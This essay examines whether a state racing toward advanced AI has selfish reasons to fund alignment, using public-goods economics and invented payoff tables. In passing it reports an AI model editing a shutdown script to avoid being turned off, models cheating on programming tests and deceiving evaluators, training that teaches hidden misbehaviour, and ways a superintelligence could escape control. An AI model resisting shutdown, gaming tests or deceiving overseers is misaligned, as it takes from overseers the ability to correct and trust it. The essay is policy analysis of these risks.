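# Is alignment a private good for a state racing to build advanced AI?

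## What it means to call alignment a private good

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them want. It matters more as systems become more capable. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as the best humans, and some researchers think that superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could follow soon after. If such a system ignored its controllers, it could do enormous damage and they might not be able to correct it in time, which researchers call loss of control.

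Governments have an interest in advanced AI because the first state to have it might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Many people who worry about this expect the competition to squeeze out safety work. One reply is that no government wants an army or a civil service that disregards its orders, so even a government that cares only about its own power should pay for alignment. On this view, alignment is a private good because the state that pays for it gets the benefit, and needs no treaty or appeal to conscience to motivate it. How well this argument works depends on what "alignment" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

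### Obedience, and to whom

Alignment here means that an AI system reliably does what those who control it intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly call a system aligned with its users or designers if it acts as they intend. A system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it is supposed to follow.

A system can be aligned in this sense even if its principal's intentions are bad. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone the system affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model succeeds, and political polarisation rises. The software and the harm to the public are the same however Mark reacts, but his reaction determines the kind of alignment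 problem. If he is dismayed, he has a direct alignment problem, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

An AI that obeys a state's orders to spy on its own citizens or attack a rival's power grid is aligned in the sense used here. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. This is consistent with the private-good argument, whose claim is only that the state gets an obedient AI, not a benevolent one.

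Even getting an AI system to obey its principal is hard. According to Korinek and Balwit, the principal has to work out what it wants, convey this to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions. In one of their examples, a man on his way to a party tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother. The brother is in the contact list as "Jonathan", so the phone calls the man's boss instead and wakes him at eleven at night. An instruction to deter an enemy leaves more room for misunderstanding than an instruction to make a phone call.

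### Four terms from economics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A private good is both rivalrous and excludable. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, and Bob can lock up the rest of the sack. A public good, such as a streetlight, is neither. If Bob pays for one, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light without leaving less for him, and he cannot stop her.

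An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that affects someone who had no part in making it. Factory smoke is the standard example of a harm, and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate other people's trees provides a benefit. The decision-maker internalises whatever part of the effect falls on them.

A joint product is a single purchase that yields a private benefit to the buyer and a public benefit to others. A flu vaccination, for example, protects both the person who gets it and the people they would otherwise have infected.

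Public goods are hard to fund because everyone would like somebody else to pay. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays the full cost, Bob gets 100 for nothing, and if Bob pays alone, he loses 50. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not contributing. The same is true for Sally, so the station isn't built even though both want it.

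### Three things called alignment

Sometimes "alignment" means a technique: the training methods, tests and monitoring tools that make systems obey. Such knowledge is non-rivalrous, meaning that one state's use of it leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the idea of a steam engine as a public good and any particular steam engine as a private one. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on this property in recommending that states publish their alignment methods. It argues that a better way of detecting deceptive AI outputs makes a rival less likely to lose control without helping it build a bigger model.

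The post makes an exception for some methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, that make the model more useful as well as more obedient. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) describes this entanglement of safety with capability as one of the main obstacles to sharing safety research. A state may therefore have reason to keep such a method secret, which would make it excludable but still non-rivalrous. Economists call this kind of good a club good. Whether the method is shared or secret, it is not a private good, and a state can always hope that somebody else will do the research.

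"Alignment" can also mean the obedience of one particular system, and here the private-good claim looks right. The owner gets the service and can deny it to others. The good is also unusually rivalrous, since an AI that carries out Washington's orders against Beijing cannot also carry out Beijing's orders against Washington. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) formalises the owner's motive, with firms in place of states. In its model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful production and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was meant to test. Every unit of capacity the agent diverts costs the owner income, so the owner has a selfish reason to want obedience.

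People also use "alignment", more loosely, to mean a world in which no AI system causes a catastrophe. That is a public good, because everyone enjoys it, including those who contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as existing examples. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels put the headline *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* over a piece about Chinese and Western AI scientists meeting in Venice. His headline is consistent with the claim that alignment is a private good, because he was referring to the safety of the world and that claim is about whether a machine obeys.

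A state that keeps its own AI system under control also reduces the danger to other countries, whether or not it cares about them. Aligning a particular system is therefore a joint product, with both a private and a public benefit. Similarly, in Pinter's model, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as the agents divert more capacity, and each owner treats the chance of that loss as given. This last assumption suits small firms better than states. One firm among thousands barely affects the common risk, whereas a state with one of the world's largest AI programmes can change it considerably and would suffer from the result. A state should therefore take more account of its effect on the common risk than Pinter's firms do, though how much more depends on how the losses from a failure would be divided.

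How much of the public good one state can supply alone depends on the type of good. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, borrowed a classification of global public goods from the economist Scott Barrett. Some goods, such as deflecting an asteroid, need only a single best effort, and one country may well find it worthwhile to make that effort for everyone. AI Impacts put the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence in this class, and predicted that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing. The classification seems right for the control technique, at least if the country that finds it shares it. Avoiding an AI catastrophe worldwide looks more like a weakest-link good, another of Barrett's classes, where supply depends on whoever does least, as in his example of disease eradication. One well-behaved superintelligence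 in America would offer limited protection if a badly controlled one escaped elsewhere, unless the first could contain the second.

### Why a joint product is bought, but not enough of it

The standard analysis is that of Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*. Their buyer divides an income between an ordinary private commodity and a second commodity, and each unit of the second yields β units of a private benefit and γ units of a public one. The buyer goes on buying the second commodity until its price p equals what one more unit is worth to him:

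p = β·v(private) + γ·v(public)

Here each v is the most the buyer would pay for one more unit of that benefit. A planner acting for everybody would use the same formula but add up the value of the public benefit over everyone who receives it. The buyer counts only his own share, so he buys too little. He still buys some, because he gets the private benefit only if he pays for it.

The following example, with invented numbers, applies this to a state. Safety effort is the time, computing power and money the state spends on aligning its AI and checking that it is aligned, rather than on making it more capable. Suppose each unit of this effort costs 10.

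| Unit of safety effort | Worth to the state: a more obedient AI | Worth to the state: less risk of catastrophe | Worth to everyone else: less risk of catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| 2nd | 10 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 3rd | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 4th | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 5th | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If safety effort only reduced the risk of catastrophe, the state would buy none, because each unit costs 10 and even the first would return only 8. Adding the benefit of an obedient AI raises the returns on the first two units to 24 and 16, so the state buys both. It doesn't buy the third, which is worth 9 to it, although the world as a whole would gain from the third and the fourth.

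Cornes and Sandler call this an "easy ride" rather than a "free ride" because the typical buyer contributes something, but less than the right amount. They propose an index of easy riding, which is the quantity that self-interested buyers purchase divided by the quantity that would be best for all of them together. In the table, the index is 2/4, or one half. They warn against reading it as a measure of welfare, and this matters a lot for AI. Half of the right effort might remove most of the danger if the first units catch the worst faults, or hardly any if a single remaining fault is enough for control to fail.

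Joint products also change how buyers respond to one another. A buyer of a pure public good tends to cut back when others contribute more, but a buyer of a joint product may contribute more as well, if the public benefit makes the private one more valuable. In *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (1994), Cornes and Sandler found that this can happen even when nobody's income changes. Their earlier paper uses NATO as an example. Nuclear deterrence covered every ally at once, and in the 1960s the smaller members could rely on it. Conventional forces mostly protect the area where they are deployed. After the alliance adopted flexible response, a doctrine that called for both nuclear and conventional weapons, an ally had less reason to cut its own budget when the others raised theirs. Sandler and Murdoch tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support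 for it.

Something similar could hold for AI. An obedient system is worth more to its owner if a rival's system has not wrecked the world, so one side's care or carelessness might encourage the same in the other. This is speculative. Cornes and Sandler assume that each party welcomes what the other buys, which is reasonable for allies, but a state may well prefer that its rival's AI obeyed orders less reliably.

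Underprovision is not inevitable in their analysis either. In larger groups, the selfish quantity and the best quantity may converge if people can have enough of the public benefit. But when there are only two buyers and both always want more of it, the selfish quantity falls short however they respond to each other. Most accounts of the AI race also involve two states.

Blomquist and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about great powers. They borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might contribute to AI safety in this way while pursuing its own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that suit it. They add that great powers acting separately may also provoke racing, which would undo part of the gain.

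### Whether there is a race

In an AI race, each state tries to build advanced AI before the other does, and hurries because it believes the other is hurrying. The states in question are usually the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

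Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has entered this race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it means to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Washington has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its export controls on advanced chips and letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

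The qualification "in public" matters because a government with a secret programme would behave in much the same way. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their evidence seems to support only the claim that nobody has shown that China is racing to superintelligence, which is weaker than the claim that it is not. This distinction affects the incentive to pay for alignment less than one might expect, because a state hurries in response to what it believes about its rival, even if that belief is false. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

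### The question in testable form

Alignment is a joint product, with both private and public benefits, so whether it is a private good has no yes-or-no answer. It is more useful to ask how much safety effort a state would make if it gave no weight to the welfare of foreigners, and how far that is from the amount needed. The amount needed is the level beyond which the costs of another unit of effort to the world as a whole would exceed its benefits. Cornes and Sandler's index is the ratio between the two amounts.

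Nobody can estimate the index for AI, because nobody knows how much effort it would take to align a superintelligence. But the two views predict different behavior. If self-interest is enough, a state should keep working on safety when its rival draws close, even without a treaty, and should put in more effort as its systems become more dangerous. If self-interest falls well short, safety effort should be among the first things a state cuts when its lead shrinks.

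## Why a state would pay for an AI that obeys it

According to one argument, self-interest will make a state spend heavily on safety. A state wants advanced AI for what the AI can do, such as designing weapons or speeding up the economy. An AI that disobeys will not do these things reliably, and a powerful one may turn on its owner. The state can make obedience more likely by putting time and money into it. On this view, alignment makes the AI more valuable to the state, which gives the state a reason to pay for alignment.

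The argument appeals to people who doubt that governments will ever act on warnings about the fate of humanity, because it does not rely on conscience.

### Versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in 2023. He thought that failure to align an AGI might well stop a developer from deploying it, mainly because of how the public would react. He expected people to ignore the danger for a while and then respond fiercely, as Americans did in early 2020, when they went from paying little attention to covid to a lockdown within weeks. He doubted that anyone would let a developer deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. So a country that wanted to beat China to AGI would need an alignment method good enough for most people to agree that it worked. In a companion post, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*,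 he complained that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders supposed.

This version applies better to companies than to states. A company needs the public and regulators to tolerate its product, but a government can authorise its own secret military programme.

*You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), from an American advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, compared a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad. If a state told such an AI to hack an enemy's servers, the AI might hack the state's own servers instead, because that was the easiest way to control its rewards. If the state asked for a bioweapon, the AI might release a plague at home. The Center concluded that safety is a part of geopolitical power, and that it wouldn't matter if China got to a misaligned AI first. That last claim goes too far, because a misaligned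 superintelligence in China would be no use to Beijing but could still do great harm in America.

More recent versions of the argument are about defence budgets. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, called alignment perhaps the most critical defensive technology. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he asked for research funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, arguing that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped control. He also wanted a "grand bargain" with China, because nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI they can reliably steer. He evidently didn't expect each country's self-interest to be enough.

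Judd Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that builds AI products and does alignment research. In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (2025), he predicted that the nation that learns to keep AI aligned will have AI that fights for its interests. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing* page, a *Wall Street Journal* piece of July 2026 argues that winning the race and making AI safe are "the same problem". AE Studio would probably gain from more spending on alignment, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

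His best evidence is the history of ChatGPT. Before 2022, language models were capable but hard to direct, and someone who asked for a recipe might get a ransom note. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more like the ones they prefer. The same underlying model now followed instructions, and it became a product people wanted. Rosenblatt credits this with adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI. He doesn't show where the figure comes from, but he seems right that people had little use for a capable model until it did what they asked.

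US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, however, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. He could still want obedient AI, since his claim is about how much speed is worth giving up for it.

### From decisive power to danger for the builder

Some people want the United States to race for superintelligence because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a system this powerful would also be stronger than its builder's armed forces. If it stopped obeying, it would threaten its builder's survival as well as everyone else's.

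One objection is that the builder has advantages that a foreign army lacks, since it owns the computers and could shut the AI down. Rendall and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent this, and could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. But the off switch doesn't really affect Katzke and Futerman's point about severity, because if the switch works, the state has not lost control. It affects how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no overall position on that.

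They do argue that losing control of superintelligence is more likely if it gives a decisive advantage. Such an advantage over rivals must include an advantage over their AI systems. If progress were slow, the rivals would see the threat coming and intervene, or the technology would spread and they would keep up. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very fast progress, perhaps because AI systems are improving their successors. Control methods that work on today's systems may not work on systems many times more capable, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

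The point about severity seems very hard to avoid if superintelligence would be decisive. The point about likelihood is weaker, since it depends on a forecast of how rivals would react and how quickly the technology would spread. Neither applies strongly to more modest systems. An AI that plans an army's supply routes could misbehave badly without endangering the state. So the state's motive of self-preservation should grow with the system's power, provided the state recognises that power before it loses control of the system.

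### Two programmes and no rival

An example with invented numbers shows how much a state should be willing to pay. Suppose only one state can build superintelligence. A system it controls is worth 100 to it, and one it loses control of is worth −100. The state can run a fast programme or a careful one.

| Programme | Chance of losing control | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
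| Fast | 20% | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 60 |
| Careful | 5% | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 90 |

The careful programme is worth 30 more, so the state should pay up to 30 for the additional care, whether in money, computing power or delay. In general, if V is the value of a controlled system and L is the cost of losing control, the most the state should pay is

(p(fast) − p(careful)) × (V + L)

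where each p is a programme's chance of losing control. Here this is 0.15 × 200, or 30.

Half of the 30 comes from V, because the state cannot use a system it cannot control. The state would pay this 15 even if the disaster harmed only other countries. The other 15 comes from L, the harm to the state itself. Katzke and Futerman in effect infer that V and L rise together. If the system were twice as powerful, so that both were 200, the state should pay up to 60. L may also be much larger than V. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because the collapse of civilisation could harm a state far more than supremacy would benefit it. If L were 300 and V were still 100, the state should again pay up to 60.

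So far this supports the private-good argument, but the state would not pay for every reduction in risk. With the same numbers, further effort that reduced the risk from 5% to 1% would be worth only 0.04 × 200, or 8, to the state. If that effort cost 10, the state would forgo it and accept a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, even though it had weighed its own interests correctly.

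The example also assumes that a careful programme exists. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk below 20%, the state would have to choose between the fast programme, worth 60, and no programme, worth nothing, so it would go ahead. With V at 100, it would refrain out of self-interest only if L were more than 400.

Experts disagree about how much safety effort can achieve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. If he is right, more effort would reduce the risk, but his 7% figure assumes that states cooperate, so it doesn't estimate what one state could achieve alone. *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against racing to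 AGI, is more pessimistic. It predicts that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it, a problem that has proved harder than many researchers expected.

Finally, the example includes neither a rival nor uncertainty about the risks. A state with a rival could lose the prize by delaying. A state that cannot tell whether its AI is aligned also cannot know which programme it is running.

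### Everyday obedience and rare cases

The premise that a disobedient AI doesn't deliver what the state wants is plainly true of an AI that ignores most of its orders, but much less true of one that follows nearly all of them and fails only in unusual circumstances. Until it fails, such an AI is worth almost as much to the state as a perfectly obedient one.

Rosenblatt reports a test in which Palisade Research, a non-profit laboratory, gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut the model off when triggered. In 79 out of 100 trials, o3 edited the script to disable the shutdown command. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time. These tests were artificial, and o3 had not escaped human control. But Rosenblatt points out that the models that behave this way are the same ones that power ChatGPT and that companies use in their work. RLHF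 had made AI obedient enough to sell, and customers bought it without any assurance that it would let itself be switched off.

Everyday obedience is also easier to buy because it is easier to test. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in every ten million requests. A test of ten thousand requests has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing this, yet over a billion requests the system would do it about a hundred times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. This lets them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. Such forecasts would be useful to a state, but they extrapolate from the kinds of query in the sample, and it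 is hard to see how the sample could include the first time a system is actually able to overpower its controllers.

Rendall and colleagues explain why good behaviour elsewhere might be a poor guide to how a system will behave on that occasion. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, but the trainers mostly don't know why the system does it, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. Two military systems could perform identically in every exercise and then act differently in a war.

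An owner's private motive to fix failures is strongest when they are visible, frequent and early. An owner won't pay to repair a fault it hasn't noticed. Frequent faults cause losses every day, and the owner can check whether a repair has stopped them. Early faults occur in systems too weak to do lasting damage, so the owner can still learn from them. One of the Center for AI Policy's examples is a chatbot that invents a peace treaty. Its developer can find that fault quickly and has strong commercial reasons to fix it. A state might lose control of a superintelligence through a very different kind of failure. The system could behave well for years and disobey once, when it was strong enough to get away with it.

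Firms in Pinter's model face a similar split: they care about the output they lose to a disobedient agent but take the common risk as given. Even if owners can pay for verification that reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. This suggests that owners left to themselves may buy too much capacity and too little verification.

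States have more reason than firms to care about rare cases. Governments maintain armies even though wars are rare, and a general staff that hands part of its work to an AI should want to know how the system will behave in a crisis as well as in routine use. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) make this case in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* They want systems whose objectives stay stable over long operations and that cannot circumvent shutdown procedures. But they also say that AI companies leave such problems unsolved because the problems have little commercial importance, and that American defence procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. They call on the government to fund the research directly and to write requirements into its contracts. If they are right about procurement, the state's interest in rare cases doesn't automatically lead to spending.

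### Whether early failures teach the right lessons

A defender of the private-good argument can accept all this and reply that commercial and military users will demand fixes for the everyday failures they see, and that the methods developed for those fixes will also prevent rarer, more dangerous failures.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the idea that society finds safety by searching for it, and that each correction makes the next one easier. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI auditor that holds realistic conversations with another model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model then scores the behaviour.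 According to Rinehart, misbehaviour scores fell substantially over 2025 even as models became more capable. He credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning showed some worrying signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, o1 often deceived its evaluators and o3 lied a lot. He now sees solid evidence that developers can manage such problems while making models more capable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also judges that most current models are pretty well aligned.

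This is evidence for the private-good argument. Companies had selfish reasons to fix these faults, and they seem to have made considerable progress without a treaty. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes of greater capability.

The lessons may not carry over if late failures have different causes from early ones. A model that cheats on a programming test does so because passing earns a reward. Better tests may cure that, but they might do nothing about a system that had acquired its own goal and was waiting for a chance to pursue it. The methods may also stop working for a more basic reason. The Center for AI Policy points out that RLHF works tolerably well while the human raters are cleverer than the model. Once a system can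 do a decade of military research in a few months, the raters will not understand much of what they are supposed to judge.

The reply also holds only if training removes a fault rather than hiding it. Developers train against the misbehaviour they can measure, so measured misbehaviour would fall either way. The Center cites a finding that trying to train dishonesty out of a model can instead teach it to recognise what triggers its bad behaviour and to hide that behaviour during training.

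Learning from mistakes also takes time. Rinehart calls it an open question whether correction can keep pace with capability, and accepts that the trend may not hold for much more powerful systems. This is a problem for anyone who combines his argument with Katzke and Futerman's, because on their account a state has most to fear from its own AI when progress is very fast, which is when it would have the fewest chances to learn from earlier failures.

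Early success could even reduce what a state is willing to pay. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent progress on alignment will make governments complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has led states to act as though deterrence will work forever. Suppose that, in the example above, the fast programme still has a 20% chance of losing control, but a run of well-behaved models has convinced the state that the figure is 7%. The state would then pay at most 0.02 × 200, or 4, more for the careful programme than for the fast one, although the careful programme is worth 30 more to it.

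## Who bears the cost when control of an AI is lost

The example of the fast and the careful programme included only the state's own losses. But much of the harm from a loss of control would fall on people in other countries, and a selfish state has no reason to make sacrifices to spare them. Self-interest therefore favours care more strongly when the state would bear more of the harm itself, and its share varies with the size of the failure.

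### From a broken tool to a global catastrophe

When a system merely fails its owner, the owner bears nearly all of the loss. If an AI planning an army's supply routes sends fuel to the wrong base, the army runs short and other countries lose nothing. Rivals may even gain. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an escaped superintelligence could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A state that took this possibility seriously would have a very strong selfish reason to keep control.

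Larger failures hurt outsiders. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft on technology races, observes that new technologies often bring "private benefits and broadly distributed risks". One of its examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms drove a burst of selling that briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars of wealth. Most of that wealth belonged to people who had nothing to do with the algorithms. Similarly, a military AI that escaped onto the internet could damage computer networks in dozens of countries.

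The builder's share of such a loss could vary widely, depending on where the damage falls. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would bear about a quarter of any damage spread evenly across the world economy. It would bear much less if the system exceeded its orders while attacking a foreign target, because a program built to break into Chinese networks would probably do most of its damage in China. A state's self-interest in preventing failures seems weakest when they are big enough to hurt many foreigners but too small to endanger the state itself.

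In a global catastrophe, the state that built the AI would also bear a small share of the harm, but its own loss would be enormous. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if everyone were equally likely to die, about 96% of the deaths would be in other countries. China, with about 17%, would bear a larger share.

### A small share of an enormous loss

Those 4% are about 340 million people, and protecting them is worth a great deal to the United States even if it ignores everyone else. Economists measure this worth with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, and that $12 million is the value of a statistical life. American agencies use such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation now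 uses $14.2 million, up from $11.8 million for 2021.

Suppose a measure reduced the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million US residents, this would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation. At $12 million per death, the measure would be worth about $4 trillion to Americans alone. If foreign lives counted at the same rate, the total would be about 25 times as large, or roughly $100 trillion. That overstates what the world would pay, since people in poorer countries can afford to spend less on safety, but the gap between the American and global figures would still be very large.

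Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a lower figure with more cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. They assume 330 million Americans and value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade then saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today.

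Shulman and Thornley compare this benefit with the cost of a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, so it passes the test. On assumptions they consider more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

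The weakest part of this calculation is the claim that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but admit that they don't have space to defend it fully. Their estimate also isn't specific to AI, since they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to pandemics. But on their cautious valuation, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near the 10% over a century that they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, unless money can do almost nothing about it.

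The value placed on a life can also be disputed. Economists infer it mainly from small risks, such as the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, and nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know. Some medical standards also place a lower value on life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost of their proposals. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the full set of proposals would cost more than it is worth, though they believe many of the individual proposals would still be worth funding.

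The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a country should spend. In his model, a typical citizen divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of the rest of the citizen's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the country should spend 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, of its income.

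His full calculation gives larger numbers. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures counts the welfare of future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

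For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that countries sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, although he accepts that nobody thinks 4% was exactly the right amount. But people were already dying of covid, whereas a state would have to spend money on reducing the risk from superintelligence before it had killed anyone.

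Jones's calculation assumes that somebody will develop AI and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he asked what risk of extinction is worth accepting to have AI at all, and found that it can be fairly large if AI also helps people live longer. A state that expects AI to cure cancer may therefore be willing to spend money on safety but not to delay AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that extends this earlier model, allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes give the state a better alternative to going ahead immediately, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

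I take the exact percentages less seriously than the general size of these numbers.

If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, the United States has selfish reasons to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on reducing catastrophic risks. Indifference to foreigners therefore can't be the main reason it spends so much less. Officials may not believe in the risk, may doubt that money would reduce it, or may fear losing a race, and leaders may not personally bear their country's losses. Indifference to foreigners matters more for expensive measures. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition of countries that split the cost should fund it.

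### What the builder leaves out

Suppose that, in the two-programme example, a loss of control would cost other countries 900, on top of the 100 it costs the state.

| Reduction in the chance of losing control | Worth to the state | Worth to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 5% | 0.15 × 200 = 30 | 0.15 × 900 = 135 | 165 |
| From 5% to 1% | 0.04 × 200 = 8 | 0.04 × 900 = 36 | 44 |

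Care is worth 30 to the state and 135 to everyone else. If the careful programme costs an extra 20, the state will choose it, and other countries will get their 135 without paying. If it costs an extra 50, the state will choose the fast programme, even though care is worth 165 to the world, more than three times the extra cost. Reducing the risk further, from 5% to 1%, is worth 44 in total, but the state would not pay 10 for it.

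The state bears a tenth of the harm from a loss of control, but it gets 18% of the benefit of the careful programme, because the programme is a joint product that also gives the state the use of an obedient AI.

The figure of 135 is based on the assumption that other countries don't mind if the state succeeds. A rival probably would mind, because the careful programme makes the state more likely to end up with a superintelligence it can use against the rival. If the rival thought that outcome would be as bad as a loss of control, the state's care would be worth nothing to the rival.

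### A careful state with a careless rival

Because of the weakest-link problem, a state that aligns its own AI perfectly can still suffer when a rival's AI escapes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every state's security.

Suppose two states each run a programme, and a failure in either would ruin both. A fast programme has a 20% chance of failure and a careful one has a 5% chance, and the failures are independent. If both states run the fast programme, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If one switches to the careful programme, the chance falls to 24%. Even if that state eliminates its own risk, the chance is still 20%. If both are careful, it is about 10%.

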